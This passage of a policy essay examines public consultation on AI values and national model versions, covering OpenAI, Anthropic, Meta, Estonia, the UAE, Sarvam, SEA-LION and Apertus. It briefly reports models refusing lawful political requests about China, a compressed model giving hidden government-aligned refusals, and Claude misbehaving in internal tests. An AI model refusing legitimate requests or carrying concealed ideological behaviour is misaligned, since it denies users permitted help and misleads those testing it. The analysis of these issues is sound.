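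They also tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences by scoring new answers to 140 prompts and showing the answers to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its comparisons. A model trained to satisfy these criteria might therefore often disappoint individuals even if it pleased the group on average.

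Anyone can download the data and compare the participants' views with OpenAI's rules. An Indian university could put the same prompts to several hundred Dalits and publish the differences. The public could not make a similar comparison when India's government consulted on its 2025 data protection rules, because the government kept the comments confidential.

### Anthropic's talks with religious groups

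In 2026 Anthropic consulted people through conversations instead of votes. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes several months of meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wanted to learn how good character develops and what it means for an AI system to be good. It hoped the meetings might inform Claude's constitution and training, and which behaviours Anthropic tests, but it did not commit to any change.

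At one meeting, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before taking an important step, and it misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much came from pausing to use the tool.

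This shows that a conversation can give a developer an idea that a survey would probably miss. But Anthropic chose the guests and did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot tell who was missing. Religious leaders may also represent people's views on caste poorly. A Hindu scholar might give very different advice from a follower of B.R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who converted to Buddhism in 1956 with hundreds of thousands of others in protest against caste. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any single tradition, which leaves its staff to decide between traditions when they conflict.

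### Global Dialogues and Meta's forums

Consultations not run by a developer can cover broader questions. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project held six rounds of Global Dialogues, in which more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries gave their views on AI after considering trade-offs and other people's opinions. AI tools helped translate and run the discussions. The rounds together averaged about 140 participants per country, with far fewer in each round, so the results are better for finding worldwide patterns than for measuring opinion in a small country.

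Participants in many countries wanted AI systems to be transparent, explain their decisions and let people challenge them. Yet 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. People who want more public control over AI therefore can't assume that the public trusts its politicians to exercise it.

The Collective Intelligence Project says users including Meta, the AI company Cohere and government safety institutes in Britain and the United States used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. These uses do not amount to a traceable change in a model's behaviour. The data are open, and more than 500 people from 30 countries used them to make games, research papers and tests of AI models, according to the project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*.

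The group also surveyed about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives on what counts as political bias in a model. More than 70% agreed across the political groups, and the exercise produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria. The participants discussed truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, the two principles in Trump's order on "woke AI". If developers use these tests for models they sell worldwide, models used in India will also be tested against Americans' definition of neutrality.

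In India, the Collective Intelligence Project works on a project called Samiksha with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays people, many of them in rural areas, to produce data for AI. Samiksha has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages on health, farming, education and law, and people have made over 100,000 assessments of models' answers. Because Indian workers write the questions as well as judge the answers, they have more control over the subject than OpenAI's participants had. But the project mainly assesses whether answers are accurate, safe and useful, so it could miss biases such as associating surnames with jobs, even in a model that gives excellent advice about crops.

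Meta has held "community forums" since 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups by video and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after the forum, so the organisers can see whether participants' views changed. In 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Participants broadly accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. In 2024 about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in a second forum on AI.

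OpenAI's participants ranked answers without hearing the arguments on each side, so Meta's method gives better evidence of what people would want after some thought. But Meta chose the topics and did not have to follow the results.

### Civil society at the Delhi summit

Campaigners had a chance to reach governments and developers together at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners, investors and academics, had spent almost a year asking India's government to include campaigners. They helped 52 civil society leaders attend, mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

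According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, about 300 academics and campaigners met on 16 February, and more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended another event the next day. Participants wanted to help set the agenda and make decisions. They also called for enforceable rules, audits and ways to complain.

The organisers obtained official recognition for their events and took part in two expert groups. They say they helped shape voluntary commitments by companies on AI in many languages. They also acknowledge that the main summit largely left out the critical discussions held at their first event.

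The AI summit in India produced little that could bind a developer. Davison (2026) reports in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* that 88 countries and international organisations signed a declaration in favour of wider access to AI and fair, trustworthy development, but that governments did not agree on how to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, called the lack of civil society involvement a "democratic deficiency".

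The campaigners' larger event also had corporate sponsors, including Google and Amazon, so groups hoping to constrain developers partly depended on developers' money to meet. That doesn't discredit the demands made there.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that consultation can make a company's decisions look democratic while the company keeps all its power. The planner Sherry Arnstein made this argument about American cities in 1969. She ranked forms of public participation on an eight-rung ladder and put consultation on the fourth rung, as a form of tokenism, because officials can listen and still do as they like. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, warning that organisations can pick the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda and the technology.

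*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) draws on earlier work about "participation-washing", in which a company appears inclusive but uses participants as cheap or unpaid labour. Ranking four answers to 20 prompts resembles the work developers pay people to do to produce post-training data. A consultation differs from that work if participants can influence the rules as well as supply the data.

OpenAI's survey is good evidence for the critics. The company chose the prompts, its models wrote the answers and interpreted the rules, and its staff decided what to change. It accepted a clarification that fitted its existing policy, but not the two proposals that would have changed the policy more. It also gained a favourable figure, 80% agreement, that it could quote to a legislator proposing to regulate it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the big developers have explored democratic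 methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

OpenAI replies that people who judge one answer at a time do not see the wider risks. A participant may like the idea of a political message written just for her without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. She may support erotica for adults without thinking about how to keep it from children. OpenAI calls the survey an early experiment and admits that its process may not provide enough legitimacy, partly because so much of it is automated. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultations as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

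Some views from outside the companies are also more favourable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's 2023 experiment points towards more democratic training, because the model trained on the public's principles did at least as well as the one trained on the company's. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises as rare exceptions in a field that otherwise gives the public no meaningful role. It contrasts this with lawmaking, where people can comment on proposed rules or serve on a jury.

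OpenAI's point about wider risks is sound, and its refusal to allow targeted political messages protects voters who never took part in the survey. Somebody should be able to reject a dangerous proposal, but that doesn't mean only the developer should have that power, especially when a proposal would cost it money. OpenAI could have explained the risks to the participants and asked them again, as Meta and Stanford do in their forums, or let an independent panel review its refusals.

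### What a binding consultation would need

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale for how much power a company has handed over to a public process. Towards the top, the company carries out the public's decision as it stands, unless a procedure agreed beforehand finds that it is not feasible. A developer that wanted to reach that point would have to accept at least four conditions:

- An independent body chooses the participants and lets them add questions.
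- The sample includes enough people from each country, and from groups such as Dalits, to measure their views separately.
- The developer commits in advance to carrying out the result, and an outsider judges any claim that it is unsafe or impossible.
- Independent testers check the model's behaviour, and check it again after each update.

The consultation would also need limits, because a majority of Indians might vote for a matchmaking model that prefers couples of the same caste. Democracies prevent an ordinary majority from removing some rights. A developer could do the same, but someone would have to decide which rights to protect.

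No major developer has yet given the public a binding vote on a model's behaviour. Facebook tried binding votes on its terms and policies, promising in 2009 to follow the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing such votes, and about 88% opposed them. Facebook had around a billion users, so the result needed roughly 300 million votes to be binding, and the company adopted the changes. A randomly chosen panel would avoid this problem because it does not depend on turnout.

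Meta, formerly Facebook, has since committed to following its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. The board's recommendations on general policy are not binding, and its members are experts whom users did not elect. But this arrangement shows that an AI developer could give an outside body the final say on individual complaints, such as a claim that a model treated a Dalit user unfairly.

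*Living constitutions* (November 2026) proposes that citizens continually revise the document used to train a publicly controlled model. It offers this process as a starting point for discussion. A government that owns or commissions a model can agree to follow such a document more easily than a foreign company can.

A government can also turn a consultation into law. In 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about online scams, and about 450 people then discussed remedies in small groups online. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring large online platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent adverts, or face fines. Foreign companies such as Meta had to comply, although they had never agreed to be bound by the discussion.

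India could ask a similar panel to consider the use of AI in hiring, include enough Dalit members to make their views clear, and require employers to use only models that pass the tests the panel recommends. The panel's decision would then have the force of Indian law, and American trade negotiators could object to it as they could to any other Indian rule.

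## National versions and locally built models

A country can also get a model with different values without changing the one everyone else uses. Its government can ask a foreign developer for a national version, as Estonia did for its schools. Or people in the country can adapt an open-weight model or train their own, as teams in Singapore, India and Switzerland have done. A national version can behave quite differently from the original, but the government decides what to ask for, and the country's people may want something else.

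### What OpenAI will change for a country

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, "in coordination with the US government" (OpenAI, 2025). Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that OpenAI had not decided how far it would customise ChatGPT, which matters to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

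OpenAI gave a partial answer on 6 February 2026. In OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), some rules cover every use of its models, including deals with governments, and others cover only the products it offers directly to consumers:

| Where the rule applies | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
| Every use of its models | No help with severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance |
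| | No use for manipulation, targeted exclusion or eroding people's part in civic life |
| | Privacy for people who talk to its models |
| Consumer products such as ChatGPT | Easy access to safety-critical information |
| | Local changes to language or tone, but not to "the substance or balance of facts presented" |
| | A notice in each answer of what kind of information the law made OpenAI leave out, and why |
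| | A label on any information OpenAI adds |

The notices would help with outright censorship. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, has been in prison since 2017. If Emirati law barred ChatGPT from repeating criticism of his trial, ChatGPT would have to notify the user that something had been left out for legal reasons. But a model trained to give the government's case at length and the criticism in half a sentence would have left nothing out, so the user would see no notice. OpenAI would have to judge whether the balance of facts had changed, and its policy gives no one outside the company a say in that.

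The rule requiring balance also applies only to consumer products, and OpenAI does not say whether a chatbot it builds for a ministry would count as one. OpenAI's ban on manipulation would still apply, but a ministry could argue that presenting its own policies favourably is ordinary public information.

### Estonia's school version

OpenAI gives Estonia's AI Leap programme as the example in its policy. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, and officials worried that students were getting answers without learning much. The government therefore wanted a chatbot that would make students do more of the work themselves.

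Ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about Greek gods when a student asks for one, but the Estonian version first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as helping students plan and getting them to explain their reasoning. The programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

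Some of the changes concern safety. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap foundation, found that students treat chatbots like diaries, mixing homework with personal troubles. He told GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a chatbot should refer a student in distress to the 112 emergency line and Estonian youth services, not to 911. The foundation's own staff can refine the app's hidden instructions, so Estonia can make some corrections without waiting for OpenAI.

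The app reached students in late January 2026, after Parliament changed the law to allow AI tools in formal teaching. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation's Estonian name, lists 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools as members. By March, 7,700 of about 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of all students. According to Fintech Baltic, the education minister said in May that about half of the students were using it, though she may have been counting everyone who had ever tried it.

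Nobody has yet shown that students learn more with the app. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, which is helping to evaluate its own product. In the spring, the researchers expected results before the end of 2026. Still, the app's behaviour has clearly changed, and a teacher can confirm this by asking it for an essay.

### A version for the UAE

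On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

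That account comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI planned to make the changes through post-training and to keep offering its global version in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. But an unnamed political consultant had told Computer Weekly in 2025 that any existing restriction on free speech in the UAE "would also apply to OpenAI".

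OpenAI and Abu Dhabi did later sign four agreements, on 2 November 2026, with Sam Altman and the crown prince attending (Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026). One is a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. In another project, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it and still make the final decision.

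The announcement does not mention a politically tuned ChatGPT. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the government's partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026. That is roughly when the talks became public. But checking food imports is a different task from describing the monarchy, and neither company appears to have announced whether they finished the tuned version or dropped it.

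### Whom the government speaks for

The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* warned that localisation could come to mean adopting a government's preferences instead of protecting people's rights. One way to test this is to ask who helped design each version.

In Estonia, the education ministry worked with university researchers, psychologists and the national language institute. About 900 students tried the app before its national release. The students had less influence over its purpose. A ministry official admitted to The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* that they "didn't like it at all" at first, because they were used to quick answers. Schools often make students do things they dislike, so the students' reaction doesn't show that the ministry ignored the public interest. Parents who object can also vote against the government.

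The rule about replying in Estonian is harder to judge. Roughly a quarter of people in Estonia speak Russian as their first language, and the government has been moving Russian-language schools over to Estonian, which many Russian speakers oppose. Under the rule, a student who thinks best in Russian gets a tutor that replies only in Estonian. This may help her learn the language, but it also builds the majority's position in a political dispute into the app.

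In the UAE, the reported talks involved OpenAI, G42 and the government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42. Neither G42 nor the government has announced any public consultation on the tuned version. Political parties are illegal, and around nine in ten residents are foreigners, including more than four million Indians, who could not vote even if the country held free elections. An Indian trader who applies to import food into Abu Dhabi therefore has no vote in the country where the model was trained or in the one where it is used.

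OpenAI's policy limits what a government can ask for, but does not require the government to consult anyone first. OpenAI could demand evidence of consultation, publish each country's instructions and let local groups run their own tests. It has a commercial reason not to insist on these measures, because the government is its customer.

A democratic government can also put its own priorities first. An Indian ministry negotiating a national version might well ask for the official map of Kashmir before equal treatment of Dalit surnames. A contract would bind the developer more firmly than a consultation does, but normally only the ministry could enforce it. A Dalit applicant would have to take the ministry to court, or use the Right to Information Act to find out what the ministry had agreed to.

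### Three local models

A country's other option is to stop depending on the developer. Interest in this grew after a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, because no foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. The cost depends mainly on whether the country starts from someone else's model.

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, puts Singapore's investment at more than $50 million. The team trained its first small models from scratch, then switched to adapting open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

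Some of the earlier models from Sarvam, an Indian start-up, were adaptations of open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Sarvam launched two larger models that it had trained from scratch, using Nvidia chips that the Indian government supplied with a subsidy of roughly $11 million. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, was also trained from scratch.

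| Model | Starting point | Main public support | Capability at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Qwen version) | Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters | Part of a programme worth over $50 million | Strong for its size in Southeast Asian languages |
| Sarvam's larger model | From scratch, 105 billion parameters | About $11 million in subsidised computing | Sarvam compared it with DeepSeek's R1, then a year old |
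| Apertus | From scratch, 70 billion parameters | About six million hours of chip time on a public supercomputer | Roughly level with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024 |

These figures show that a country can train a useful model for far less than the leading developers spend. They count different things, though, so they do not show that Sarvam's model was five times cheaper than Singapore's. The models trained from scratch were a year or more behind the best foreign models when they appeared, and the foreign models have improved a great deal since. A ministry can accept this gap for answering routine questions in Tamil, but a programmer will usually choose the better model.

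Getting people to use a local model is harder than building one. Users downloaded Sarvam's Mistral-based model at most a few hundred times in its first two days, which drew public mockery. Download counts exclude people who use a model through an app, though, and Sarvam gained an important customer in 2025, when UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, agreed to use its technology for voice services and fraud alerts. In Indonesia, the technology company GoTo based its own Indonesian models on SEA-LION. Taiwan started its TAIDE model with about $7.4 million, but Anthony suggests that reaching wide use could cost billions.

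The developers have measured language skills much more thoroughly than values. One exception is Kalahi, a 2024 test by researchers at AI Singapore and elsewhere, with 150 prompts about situations that Filipinos might face. The best model they tested chose a suitable answer 46% of the time, compared with 89% for Filipinos. The test gives developers a target, but it doesn't show how much adapting a model improves its score.

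Apertus's developers set out its values in a Swiss AI Charter, which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. During training, they had another model use the charter to score answers on controversial subjects. They also published the recipe for the training data, so outsiders can look for the source of a fault as well as test for it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow this much scrutiny, but researchers still wrote the Apertus charter, just as employees write the equivalent documents at those companies.

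The available evidence on caste is discouraging. BharatGPT, an Indian model, was among those that rated marriages within a caste more highly than marriages between castes in the study of matrimonial profiles. An Indian developer may understand caste better than a Californian one, but its staff may come mostly from dominant castes. Training on more Indian text could even strengthen the link between surnames and occupations, because that link is common in Indian newspapers and matrimonial adverts.

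### What stays from the original model

A team that adapts an open-weight model usually trains it on more text in local languages and then repeats some of the post-training. The model keeps much of what it learned before, including associations nobody thought to check for. For example, training Qwen on a million more pages of Indonesian may not change how it answers questions about Beijing.

Chinese models are the clearest case. As the petition test showed, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often refuse lawful political requests about China. A Philippine school that uses a tutor built on one of these models should test what the tutor teaches about the South China Sea, where China and the Philippines have rival claims. Meta's Oversight Board, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, warns that applications built on major models could inadvertently spread some governments'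 restrictions to other countries.

Developers can remove some of these restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity identified about 300 subjects on which the original followed the Chinese government's line, then trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. Later, Can Rager and colleagues searched a smaller version for forbidden topics and found that it answered freely at full precision, but that a compressed copy gave refusals in line with Beijing's position.

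Poorer countries may rely on compressed models because these run on cheaper hardware. An agency that checks only the full model and then gives schools a compressed one has not tested the model the schools will use.

A model can also take on values from outside the country where it was first built. Rager's team found that a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers also reproduced official Chinese positions. A government that rejects Chinese models but trains an American one on their answers could import the same values, and it would notice only if it knew where its training data came from.

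### Does an alternative improve the terms?

A government that can credibly walk away from a foreign developer should be able to get more from it. Anthony argues that smaller countries should also negotiate together, as members of the African Union or ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) could. The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence so far that local models have made foreign developers change the values in their own models.

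Estonia wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with Mistral, but decided Mistral's product was not ready. The government then made deals with OpenAI and Google. It barred them from training on student data and specified which data centres they could use. It also said it would negotiate with any European developer whose model met its criteria. Having two suppliers probably helped Estonia get its terms, but OpenAI already promised not to train on data from ChatGPT Edu, so it gave up little by accepting the training ban.

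The tutoring changes may not have cost OpenAI much either. The company already had a study mode that guides students through problems, and its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that early research on that mode found promising gains. Estonia, with 1.3 million people and no leading model of its own, got a substantial change because it wanted something OpenAI was happy to sell. It has not tested whether OpenAI would accept an expensive or embarrassing change.

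The UAE has more to offer. It has developed its own models, including Falcon, and Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* that G42's chief executive called open frontier models "essential" when the company joined the alliance. But money explains OpenAI's interest at least as well. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes plans for a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American ones. India cannot easily match that, but its huge number of users gives it a different kind of influence.

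Competition in India has mostly affected prices. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. Users benefited, but a local company that needs paying customers will struggle against a better product that costs nothing. If the local company fails, the government loses its local alternative and the foreign developer can raise prices.

Governments could use their purchases more effectively than they have. Malaysia's and Indonesia's trade agreements with the United States let both governments set conditions on what they buy. Either could require any chatbot it pays for, foreign or local, to pass tests written by outside groups, and to pass them again after every update. India could require similar tests on caste, which would apply to Sarvam's models as well as OpenAI's.

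Open-weight models also give people an alternative to the model their government chose. Albergotti expects governments to have more trouble controlling AI than social media, because some open models are small enough to run on a phone and dissidents can adapt and share them. An Emirati who distrusts an official chatbot could use one of these models in private, but she could not replace the model that an official consults about her permit.
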